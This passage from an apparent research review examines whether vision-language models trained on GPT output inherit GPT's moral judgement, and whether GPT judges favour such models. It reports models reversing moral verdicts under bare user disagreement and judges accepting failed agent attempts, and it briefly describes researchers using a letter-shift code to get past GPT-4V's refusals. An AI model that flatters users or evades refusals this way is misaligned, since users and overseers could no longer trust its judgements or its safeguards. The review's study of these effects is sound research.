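LLaVA scored 51.90% on judgement, which gives *r* = 0.09 with GPT-4o as the teacher. A model that had copied all of GPT-4o's moral judgement but understood only one scene in eleven would get the same score.

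Weak vision can lower a model's score on moral and social tests. Yan and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions and retested ten models. One of them, mPLUG-Owl2, combines a CLIP encoder like LLaVA-1.5's with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its average over the three tasks rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, slightly above the 67.0% of the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. LLaVA wasn't among the ten, but it might well have improved too.

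Poor vision is a less convincing explanation for low scores on the response task, where the model can read both lines in the question. A preference for options in one position could also lower scores. Yan and colleagues shuffled the options, so a model that always picked the first would score about 50%, and they report that such preferences lowered the scores of several weak models. Gemini-1.5-Pro did well on the other two tasks but scored only 60.00% on this one.

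### How stable the verdicts are

Comparing models' values assumes that each model has fairly stable tendencies. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*. They showed a model an image and asked whether the behaviour was morally wrong, then sent the image again with a message that disputed the answer but gave no new evidence. They used 1,264 expert-labelled photographs from Moralise and 600 pictures from MM-MoralBench.

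LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, from the generation after LLaVA-1.5, reversed its verdict on 40.9% of the Moralise images and 61.83% of the MM-MoralBench ones, compared with 2.53% and 8.7% for GPT-4o. This LLaVA does not appear to have learned to keep to its verdicts as GPT-4o does.

Part of the difference, though, arises because Rabby and colleagues count a reversal only when both answers are definite. On Moralise, GPT-4o seldom switched from one definite verdict to the other, but the share of images for which it gave no definite verdict rose from 22.17% to 45.37% after the user disagreed. LLaVA always gave a definite answer.

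In its first answers, LLaVA labelled 99.67% of the MM-MoralBench pictures morally wrong, compared with 35.12% for GPT-4o. Half of the pictures show acceptable behaviour, so this would score about 50%, the same as guessing, even though the answers were far from random. "Morally wrong" was option B in every question, so the pattern may reflect a bias towards the letter B rather than a moral judgement. A tester would have to swap the options to tell a strict model from one with this bias.

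The wording of the prompt also affects how often models reverse their answers. Rabby and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the model reason step by step from what is visible and tells it that disagreement alone is no reason to change its answer. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-2B's reversals on Moralise fell from 26.98% to 0.71%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's reversals on MM-MoralBench rose from 6.67% to 15.00%.

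Other small changes to the input have similar effects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tried five on 23 open models, again with Moralise:

- adding an invented cultural or legal justification to the question
- starting the model's answer for it with the opposite verdict
- denying its verdict for up to five turns
- writing the false justification on the image
- putting a tick or a cross on the image

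On average, a change of this kind reversed 40.3% of verdicts. The rate was 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 26.6% for InternVL3-14B. LLaVA is about average among open models, so these results don't suggest that training on GPT text makes verdicts harder or easier to reverse. The study didn't include a GPT model, so it can't show whether LLaVA's weak points match GPT's.

Models in the LLaVA series vary widely in how easily their verdicts change. Repeated denial reversed about 97% of verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna, but only about 17% from the 34-billion-parameter version. A tick or cross changed only about 2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's verdicts, which could mean that its verdicts are stable or that it barely detects the symbol.

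Models can also answer the same dilemma differently when it is presented as a picture instead of text. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated dilemmas in which an action saves some people and sacrifices others, at ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. They presented each dilemma as a short text, as the model's own caption of a rendered scene, and as the scene itself with the description written in it.

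Most models responded sensibly when the dilemmas were presented as text. Llama-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With the image, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed most, with a probability of acting near 0.1 with text and near 1.0 with images, however many people the action would save.

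The models' transcriptions of the embedded text were over 95% similar to the original, so misreading the images is an unlikely cause. Captions mostly gave the same results as short texts, so the extra detail isn't the main cause either. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training on text does not fully carry over to images. If so, a value that LLaVA learned from GPT's text could appear in a text test but not in an image test.

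### Equal scores and shared errors

By 2026 some open models had nearly caught up with GPT-4o on the moral tasks. In Yan and colleagues' newer results, Qwen2.5-VL-32B averages 69.9% across the three tasks, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o and 77.1% for GPT-5. On the response task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 83.9% and GPT-4o scores 86.0%.

It would be easy to read this as a sign of shared values, or even of a shared teacher. But two models that are each right 70% of the time could make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. A test for inherited judgement has to look at the individual answers. If *c* is the share of two-option questions on which two models give the same answer, and *a* and *b* are their accuracies, then

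$$c_0 = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

Here $c_0$ is the agreement expected if two models' errors are unrelated, and κ measures how far their actual agreement is above or below it. For two models with 70% accuracy, $c_0$ is 0.58, and κ depends on which questions they miss, even though their average scores stay the same. If they miss the same questions, they always agree and κ is 1. If they never miss the same question, they agree on 40% of questions and κ is −0.43.

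A high κ between the student and GPT would not by itself prove inheritance, because any two models tend to miss the same hard or wrongly labelled questions. The student's κ with GPT also has to be higher than its κ with an unrelated model of similar ability.

Yan and colleagues compared models with one another by correlating their scores by task and foundation, rather than their individual answers. They found very similar profiles within model families and suggest that models inherit moral decision patterns from their family's pretraining. Such profiles are too coarse to identify a teacher, because GPT-4o's accuracies on the six foundations have the same correlation, 0.98 after rounding, with those of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. All three models do best on fairness and care and worst on sanctity. In the study behind the original vignettes, however, people rated violations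 of sanctity as the most wrong, narrowly ahead of violations of fairness and care.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, LLaVA-1.5-13B only partly matches this profile. Like GPT-4o, it scores best on care and fairness, but its third-best foundation is sanctity, GPT-4o's worst. This could easily be noise, because LLaVA scored at chance on two of its three tasks.

Similar averages can also hide differences between two versions of a model. GLM-4.1V-9B scores 62.8% overall, and the version trained to reason at length scores 61.9%. The reasoning version scores higher on classification (63.3%, up from 55.3%) but lower on response (57.0%, down from 63.9%).

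### Social bias in GPT and LLaVA models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and LLaVA-v1.6 for social bias. They collected 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five ethnic groups and seven occupations, and asked the models to guess each person's income, education, politics and religion from a list of options. They reported which groups each model linked with which traits, so readers can compare the pattern of each model's errors as well as the amount.

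GPT-4V and LLaVA mostly differ in how they judge people. GPT-4V labelled people Christian whatever their ethnicity, while LLaVA's choice of religion varied with ethnicity. For politics, GPT-4V mostly chose one of the two liberal options, while LLaVA's answers were more varied and leaned towards the two communitarian ones. LLaVA's income estimates were higher for men, as were GPT-4V's education estimates. Gemini's estimates of both were higher for men, so even a general tendency to favour men isn't specific to GPT and models trained on its output.

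However, the models did not answer under the same conditions. GPT-4V refused the multiple-choice questions in plain English, so Huang and colleagues asked them in a simple letter-shift code to get around the refusals. GPT-4o still declined to answer. LLaVA couldn't read the code and answered the plain questions. Willingness to guess a stranger's religion is itself a disposition, and LLaVA clearly showed more of it than either GPT model.

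The models' descriptions of the same photographs look more alike. Huang and colleagues listed the ten words that most distinguished each model's descriptions of women from those of men. LLaVA's list shares nine words with GPT-4o's, including "blazer", "blouse" and "styled", seven with GPT-4V's and seven with Gemini's. Since all the models described the same clothes, much of this overlap must come from the pictures. LLaVA-1.6 also can't have been trained on GPT-4o's output, because it came out several months before GPT-4o. Still, the resemblance is in descriptions, the kind of text GPT writes for training sets, and not in the direct judgements.

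Zhang and colleagues also measured social bias. GPT-4o and LLaVA look similar on one test and far apart on another. In the first, models wrote freely about images of people, and a program rated how positive the text was. The bias score is the difference between the most and least positively described groups. For gender, it was 0.042 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.032 for GPT-4o, and for profession, it was 0.225 and 0.217 respectively. The score doesn't show which group was described more positively, so two models would score the same if one favoured men and the other favoured women by the same amount.

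In the second test, models answered closed questions that each have a correct, unbiased answer. GPT-4o was right on 82.46% of the gender questions and LLaVA-1.5-13B on 62.09%. BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL, which was not trained on GPT-generated instructions, was right on 72.75%, closer to GPT-4o than LLaVA was.

### Isolating the teacher

None of these comparisons isolates what GPT's data contributed, because the models differ in too many other ways.

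LLaVA's base language model, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT output before any training on images, while BLIP-2 uses OPT or Flan-T5. But Vicuna alone can't explain LLaVA's score, because classification accuracy with the same Vicuna-13B is 33.97% in LLaVA-1.5, 14.40% in InstructBLIP and 8.79% in MiniGPT-4.

LLaVA uses CLIP as its vision encoder and the other two models use EVA-CLIP, so the encoder may also account for part of the gap.

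Qwen2.5-VL's overall moral score rises from 53.0% with 3 billion parameters to 69.9% with 32 billion. Yan and colleagues found that larger models mainly made fewer visual errors, and made almost as many of the errors that also occurred with text.

Qwen3-VL-8B and a separately trained version that reasons at length have almost the same overall score, 64.8% and 65.1%, but the reasoning version scores 9.9 points higher on liberty and 4.7 points lower on care. Adding safety training after the GPT data, or removing refusals from the data beforehand, could also change a model's scores.

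A cleaner experiment would train two models from the same encoder and language model, on the same images in the same order, using human captions for one and GPT-4o's captions for the other. Deitke and colleagues trained such a pair on PixMo's images but did not compare the two models' values. None of the moral and social studies described above includes this comparison.

The language model should have public training data with as little GPT text as possible, or both twins may already have GPT's habits. Their later fine-tuning must be identical and free of GPT answers. A third model, trained on captions from an unrelated model such as Gemini, would show whether any difference comes from GPT specifically or from machine-written captions of any kind. Each version also needs several training runs, since Tang and Yen's gaps varied by several points between runs.

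The tests should include moral questions as text and as images, with the options in both orders, and pictures in which only the person's gender or ethnicity changes. The result to look for is extra agreement with GPT-4o on individual answers:

$$D = \big[A(S_G, G) - A(S_H, G)\big] - \big[A(S_G, O) - A(S_H, O)\big]$$

*A* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. $S_G$ is the twin trained on GPT-4o's captions, $S_H$ is the twin trained on human captions, *G* is GPT-4o, and *O* is an unrelated model of similar ability. The second bracket removes agreement that comes from $S_G$ being better at the test. For example, if $S_G$ and $S_H$ agree with GPT-4o on 64% and 60% of questions, and with the unrelated model on 61% and 59%, then *D* is (64 − 60) − (61 − 59) = 2 percentage points.

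An effect that small would be hard to establish. If the twins differ on a fifth of 2,000 questions in whether they agree with GPT-4o, the standard error of the first bracket alone is about one point, and variation between training runs would add to it. A difference of zero would also be limited evidence of no effect, because a language model tidied PixMo's human captions and may have given both twins some of the same habits. Training another twin on the raw transcripts would help check for this.

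## Why GPT judges favour GPT-trained models

Most of the moral and social tests in the previous section have fixed answers, so a program can score them. Tests that ask for a description or advice usually have no answer key, so researchers often have a GPT model score the replies. If the model under test learned from GPT's text, it may score higher partly because it writes like the judge.

### Single scores and pairwise choices

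A judge model can give each answer its own score, as GPT-4V did when it rated the VLFeedback answers from 1 to 5. Some methods also average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the weighted average is 3.9.

In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Careful testers show the judge each pair in both orders.

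A judge that adds half a point to every answer inflates individual scores but doesn't change which answer wins a pairwise comparison. A slight preference for one writing style, however, can decide every close comparison.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, as when GPT-4o overrates a caption it wrote. Preference leakage inflates the scores of other models trained on data from the judge or a related model. For example, GPT-4o may overrate a caption by a Mistral or LLaVA model trained on GPT text. A leaderboard can prevent self-preference by leaving out the judge's own entry. Preference leakage is harder to prevent because the trained model has a different name and developer, and the developer often doesn't disclose which model generated the training data.

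### Self-preference in judges that see images

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so researchers need another assessment of the same answers to find out whether it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts reference judgements of quality from the scores that a judge gives its own answers.

 

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) compared each judge's scores with those of other judges. Twelve multimodal models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three LLaVA models, each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without.

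Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge *j* gives to the captions of writer *i*. Koyama and colleagues standardised these averages twice:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\mathrm{sd}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\mathrm{sd}_j(z_{ij})}$$

The first step removes differences in how lenient the judges are, and the second removes differences in how good the writers are. When *i* and *j* are the same model, the result measures self-preference. It is positive if the judge rates its own captions higher, relative to its other scores, than the average judge rates those captions.

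All twelve models had positive values. GPT-4o's was among the lowest, at 0.55 with reference captions and 1.08 without. InternVL2.5-8B's was about 3.0 in both cases, close to the maximum of 3.3 possible with twelve judges.

LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector and fine-tuning data, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions generated by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. This resembles preference leakage, but Koyama and colleagues compared released models, so they could not separate the effects of shared data and shared parts.

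### Three teachers and their students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained text-only students specifically to test for leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers separately, which gave six students.

Both student models were base versions that had not been trained as assistants, so that they would not start with habits from other teacher models. This may not have fully worked for Qwen, since the output of a smaller Qwen2.5 base model often identifies it as GPT.

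The researchers paired students of the same base model and had the teachers judge their answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard with 500 difficult questions and AlpacaEval 2.0 with 805 questions. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate of teacher *i*'s student when model *j* is the judge, the preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

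Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, and in 45% when Gemini is. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins the other 40% and 55%. Averaged across the two judges, GPT-4o's student wins 52.5% and Gemini's wins 47.5%. Each student's win rate is 7.5 points above its average when its own teacher is the judge, so the score is the average of 7.5/52.5 and 7.5/47.5, or 15.0%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student, which is 15 points here.

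| Student model | Teachers, also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
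| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The score doesn't identify which judge is biased. In the invented example, if people would also pick GPT-4o's student 60% of the time, GPT-4o is a fair judge and the whole 15% comes from Gemini. Li and colleagues therefore had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority votes, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. So the 23.6% and 27.9% overstate GPT-4o's own bias.

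### The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama

A score near zero means that GPT-4o and Llama gave each student about the same win rate. This could be because both judges are fair or because they share a bias. If Llama writes much like GPT-4o and rewards the same style, both judges could favour these two students over one trained on Gemini's output or human writing, and the score for this pair would still be near zero.

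Additional runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge make it less likely that Gemini is the only biased judge. The GPT-4o and Claude pair had average scores of 10.4% with Mistral and 11.7% with Qwen, though bias in either judge could produce these scores. The Llama and Claude pair again scored near zero, at −3.5% and 0.9%. This may be because Llama's style lies between those of GPT-4o and Claude, but nobody has tested this.

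Replacing a GPT judge with Llama may therefore not give a GPT-trained student a fairer score. The replacement has to differ from GPT in what it rewards, and using a model from another company doesn't guarantee that.

### Relatedness, training method and share of data

The next experiments used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Setting | Average preference leakage score |
|---|---|
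| Judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| Judge's student is the teacher, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Judge's student is the teacher, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Judge from the teacher's series | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series of the same family | 2.8% |
| Student learns from the judge's preferences through DPO | 5.2% |
| Student only sees four of the teacher's answers in its prompt | −2.7% |

In the second and third settings, a Mistral model trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training data for a fresh Mistral model. Almost all of the leakage remained, so a GPT judge might also favour models trained on Share-Captioner's 1.2 million captions, which come from GPT only indirectly. However, the two Mistral models started from the same weights, which may have made the transfer easier.

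In the same-series comparison, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The older judges were GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older judges' low score may partly reflect weaker judging, because a judge that often picks at random can't consistently favour any student.

DPO gave the student less of its teacher's prose to imitate, because other models wrote the answers in the preference pairs. This may explain DPO's low score, which is surprising given that DPO trains the student on the same preferences the judge later applies. If this holds for images, a GPT judge should favour a model trained on GPT-written captions more than one trained on GPT's ratings.

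Li and colleagues replaced some of the teacher's answers with human-written text or other models' answers, and leakage fell as the teacher's share fell. They tested shares from 10% to 70% and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Smaller students mostly had higher scores. The score fell from 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% for one with 8 billion, and from 31.8% to 25.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 students. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mainly learns features that recur in every answer, such as the format. These differences are modest compared with the effect of rewording the judge's prompt, which raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

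### Subjective questions and tests of values

Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It was also higher when the reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned fairness than when they concerned completeness. GPT-4o sorted the questions and reasons into these categories, so the boundaries depend on its judgement. One sentence in the paper states that leakage is greater on objective questions, but this contradicts the paper's results and conclusion, so it is probably a mistake.

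The Bradley–Terry model from the section on value labels suggests why the type of question matters. Let Δ be how much better the student's answer is and *b* the judge's liking for the student's style:

$$P(\text{judge picks the student}) = \sigma(\Delta + b)$$

With *b* = 0.4 and two equally good answers, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the student's answer is clearly better, with Δ = 3, it rises only from 0.95 to 0.97. A correct proof beats a wrong one whatever its style, but two thoughtful replies to a moral dilemma may be so close in quality that style can determine which one the judge prefers.

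Most open-ended tests of values use questions of this second kind. Suppose a GPT judge rates how considerate a model's advice is. A GPT-trained student may have learned to weigh both sides and end with a caution, and the judge may reward that pattern whether or not the advice is considerate. The score then can't show whether the student has good values or just resembles GPT in its values or prose. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, although GPT may still have influenced them by writing the questions.

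### How a judge can favour a student it doesn't recognise

Li and colleagues asked each of the three judges whether an answer came from a student trained on that judge's data. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time when shown one answer and 52.0% when choosing between two, no better than guessing. Gemini was right 53.2% of the time on single answers and 44.2% on pairs. Llama was right on only 29.8% of pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It may have distinguished between the answers but picked the wrong one, or it may have tended to choose whichever answer was in a particular position.

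The students' answers contain identifiable traces of their teachers. After training on examples, BERT, a small text model, correctly identified which of the three teachers a student had 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A judge could favour familiar text without identifying its source. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models overrate text to which they assign a high probability. Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers makes the student more likely to write text to which the teacher assigns a high probability, so the teacher may overrate the student's answers when it acts as a judge.

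To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite removed style, to 9.8% when it removed format and to 11.2% when it removed distinctive wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or format lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and removing distinctive wording barely changed it.

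Style and format therefore account for a good part of the leakage. The rest could come from imperfect rewriting or from the content of the answers. Tang and Yen found that a teacher's harm avoidance still passes to students after paraphrasing, so a judge that was also the teacher might be rewarding choices the student learned from it. That would be harder to call an error, because the judge would be applying its values consistently, but its preference would still be little evidence of whether those values are good.

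### Attempts to correct the judge

Li and colleagues tested several corrections on answer pairs that people had already compared. They measured error bias, which is

$$E = P(\text{judge picks } S \mid \text{people pick } O) - P(\text{judge picks } O \mid \text{people pick } S)$$

where *S* is the answer that the judge may favour and *O* is the other one. If the judge wrongly picks *S* in 30% of the pairs where people preferred *O*, and wrongly picks *O* in 12% of the pairs where people preferred *S*, the error bias is 18 points. With GPT-4 as the model under study, it started at 17.8.

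| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration was the only correction that helped much. It estimates the judge's bias separately for each kind of case, using similar held-out examples, and adjusts the verdict accordingly. To use it, testers have to know which answers come from a student model related to the judge, and developers often don't disclose that.

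The main text and the appendix give conflicting descriptions of the test pairs. In the main text, one answer in each pair came from a GPT-4 student such as Vicuna, but in the appendix, GPT-4's own answers were paired with a student's. If the appendix is right, the test measured self-preference more than leakage.

Another approach is to combine judges. Koyama and colleagues averaged the scores of five multimodal judges, including GPT-4o, with weights fitted to human ratings. The preference for GPT-4o's captions fell from 1.08 to 0.23. Agreement with people rose slightly on one caption benchmark, from 56.1 to 56.4, and fell on another, from 61.5 to 59.0.

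*CoEval* (2026) prevents judges from scoring models in their own family. This removes family preference from the ranking, but a rule based on family names would still let a GPT judge score a Qwen model trained on GPT captions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that judges from different developers may also agree because they learned from the same teacher. Judges trained on GPT's verdicts are an example, and *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that one such judge overrated GPT-4's answers.

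### Later tests, with and without images

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with multimodal students and a multimodal judge. In the nearest text-only test, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite and Qwen students on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 dental-hygiene examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured such students, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training data grew. None of the seven measures showed this in both students. For correctness, the difference grew by 0.109 for Qwen and shrank by 0.053 for Granite.

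This is weak evidence against leakage. Claude wrote all the fine-tuning data in every condition, so the share of Claude text, which mattered in Li and colleagues' experiment, never varied. There was also no student model trained on another teacher's output, and no expert grading.

*ConceptMix++* (2025) checked for preference leakage in a system that improves prompts for image generators. GPT-4o had both guided the improvements and scored the final images. When InternVL3-8B guided the improvements and GPT-4o only scored the images, the gains were nearly unchanged. This suggests little preference leakage in that system, but the experiment did not include student models trained on GPT text.

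Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, compared judges' scores with human ratings. They tested five models on prompts that are harmful only when paired with a picture, such as a plan to print a million of "these" with a picture of a banknote. As a judge, GPT-4o overrated GPT-5's answers by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, more than any other model's. Noe and colleagues call this a clear self-enhancement effect.

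However, Gemini-3-Flash overrated the same GPT-5 answers by 0.90 points. Gemini was also more lenient in general, and once each judge's average leniency is subtracted, GPT-4o favoured GPT-5 by about 0.4 points more than Gemini did. This is some evidence that GPT-4o favours models from its own family, but it comes from at most 80 answers per model and doesn't cover student models from other families.

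Other tests of social judgement found little bias of this kind. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet rate the same answers for gender bias, and their ratings differed little, even for GPT-5's answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Detailed criteria for what counts as biased or unsafe may reduce the influence of a judge's own preferences, though neither study tested this.

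Newer models can still judge better when the text is familiar. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judge models by how well they judged pairs of generated conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had written them, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other judges' ranks changed little.

### Agreement bias

A multimodal judge can also be too generous to an unrelated model. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models from more than 13 families judge whether software agents and robots had completed tasks, such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case into a shopping cart. The judges often accepted failed attempts and wrote reasons to justify them, a tendency that Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Some judges detected only half the failures.

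The bias persisted across more than 28 sets of instructions and when the agent was built on a different model from the judge, so choosing an unrelated judge doesn't remove it. Majority voting didn't remove it either, because repeated verdicts from the same judge are biased in the same direction.

Noe and colleagues found similar leniency towards written answers. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o flagged only 34% of the responses that people had rated unsafe. So a GPT-trained student could get a good safety score from GPT-4o even without leakage.

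Andrade and colleagues reduced agreement bias by splitting the judgement into two steps. Before seeing what the agent did, the judge describes what success would look like. It then compares the attempt with that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. In a test of values, a GPT judge could similarly describe a good answer before reading the student's. That might make it less lenient, but it would still be judging by GPT's own standard.

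## Human checks on benchmarks and automatic judges

Most benchmark developers who want a standard other than GPT have people rewrite test items, check labels or rate answers. The case for these human checks depends on five claims, some of which have much better support than others.

1. Open multimodal models learn from GPT outputs. Developers' own papers document this for many models, including LLaVA and Phi-4-reasoning-vision.
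2. This training can pass on GPT's habits of judgement as well as its facts. The evidence is direct for GPT's ratings, because training on GPT-4V's preferences changed how a student answered loaded requests. For ordinary answers, the best evidence comes from text-only students of altered Qwen and Mistral teachers.
3. GPT models also write or score many of the tests. Benchmark papers state this openly, as with GPT-4's scoring of MM-Vet.
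4. A GPT judge gives GPT-trained models higher scores than people would. Experiments with text-only students support this, but nobody seems to have repeated them with images. There is even less evidence about tests that GPT wrote but did not score.
5. People's ratings don't share this bias. That is true only if the raters form their views without GPT's help, and the ratings are useful only if the raters resemble the people whose judgement the test should represent.

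When the same model's weights or outputs went into making both the judge and the student, their agreement is weaker evidence of quality, even if GPT's judgement is good. Suppose half of a student's answers to moral questions are good, and a judge approves 90% of those. If the judge approves only 40% of the bad answers, an approved answer has a 69% chance of being good. If it shares the student's habits and approves 80% of the bad answers, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% for an answer that hasn't been judged.

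### Experts who revise a machine's draft

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tests fairness, ethics, empathy and four other principles. Its roughly 32,000 test items are based on about 1,500 news photographs and include translations and blurred or damaged copies of the pictures. GPT-4o drafted captions, test items and tags for each visible person's age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and sport. Ten experts in computer science, ethics, social science and psychology then revised or rejected the drafts. A senior reviewer settled disagreements and recorded the reasons.

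This procedure should catch most misread pictures and openly stereotyped wording, but it is less likely to catch a slanted phrase that seems natural to everyone involved. When an expert accepts a draft unchanged, GPT-4o's wording becomes the reference answer, even though Raza and colleagues say its drafts never serve as the correct answers because experts finalise every label. The paper also describes some questions as written by annotators in one place and drafted by GPT-4o in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the final text came from GPT-4o.

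GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and it came first overall. This doesn't show that drafting the items helped it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat it on fairness and understanding, and LLaVA-v1.6 came first on robustness to damaged pictures, where GPT-4o came ninth. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that drafting items with a model and then testing the same model family on them can be somewhat circular.

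The human checks have a bigger gap in the scoring. The experts reviewed the items, but a judge model scored the answers for bias, harmful content, empathy and several other qualities. GPT-4o got 95 out of 100 for empathy and LLaVA-v1.6 got 70. Raza and colleagues adjusted the judge's prompts using examples that experts had annotated. They didn't measure how often the judge agreed with people, and they advise readers to treat the scores as estimates. Any bias in the judge would affect these scores, even if the experts had checked the items carefully.

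Reviewers can also approve an answer without asking whether the question is good. One multiple-choice item asks which ethnic background an athlete might represent, judging by his appearance and outfit. The instructions allow the model to reply "Uncertain", but the scoring counts this as incorrect, though not as biased. A model that declines to guess strangers' ethnicity therefore loses accuracy. GPT-4o was similarly reluctant to guess people's religion and politics when Huang and colleagues asked it to, so the scoring here could even penalize a GPT-like habit.

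### Annotators who choose between machine-made candidates

People had less control over the text of MM-MoralBench, but it is based on the psychologists' 116 vignettes. GPT-4o wrote ten variants of each, keeping the core event and changing the characters and location. It also wrote the morally wrong line and the acceptable line for each speech bubble. Yan and colleagues then produced ten candidate pictures and pairs of lines for every scenario. Three annotators from their own institution independently picked the best combination, and voted when they disagreed.

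The annotators checked whether the images were distorted, whether they matched the described people and place, and whether the lines were clearly offensive or clearly inoffensive. The label for whether the act was wrong came from the original vignette, which limits GPT-4o's influence on the answer key. But a new setting can change how serious an act seems, and a vote on the best picture won't necessarily reveal that.

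The answer key treats a picture of a man taking a train seat next to a woman as acceptable, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B labelled his behaviour wrong after reasoning about whether he was targeting her. Yan and colleagues describe this as overthinking. The item itself could also be weak, because the line was supposed to remove any offensive intent and some people might still find the behaviour uncomfortable. The vote could only choose among the candidates provided. If GPT-4o tends to cast a certain kind of person as the offender, that tendency could appear in all ten candidates.

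To check whether GPT-4o's role favoured GPT models, Yan and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro write a second version of the test and ran ten models on both. Overall results on the two versions had a correlation of 0.992, and GPT-5 came first each time. This doesn't rule out a small advantage for GPT models. Scores on the original test range from 43% to 77%, so the correlation mostly reflects the distance between weak and strong models, and would stay high if one model gained a few points.

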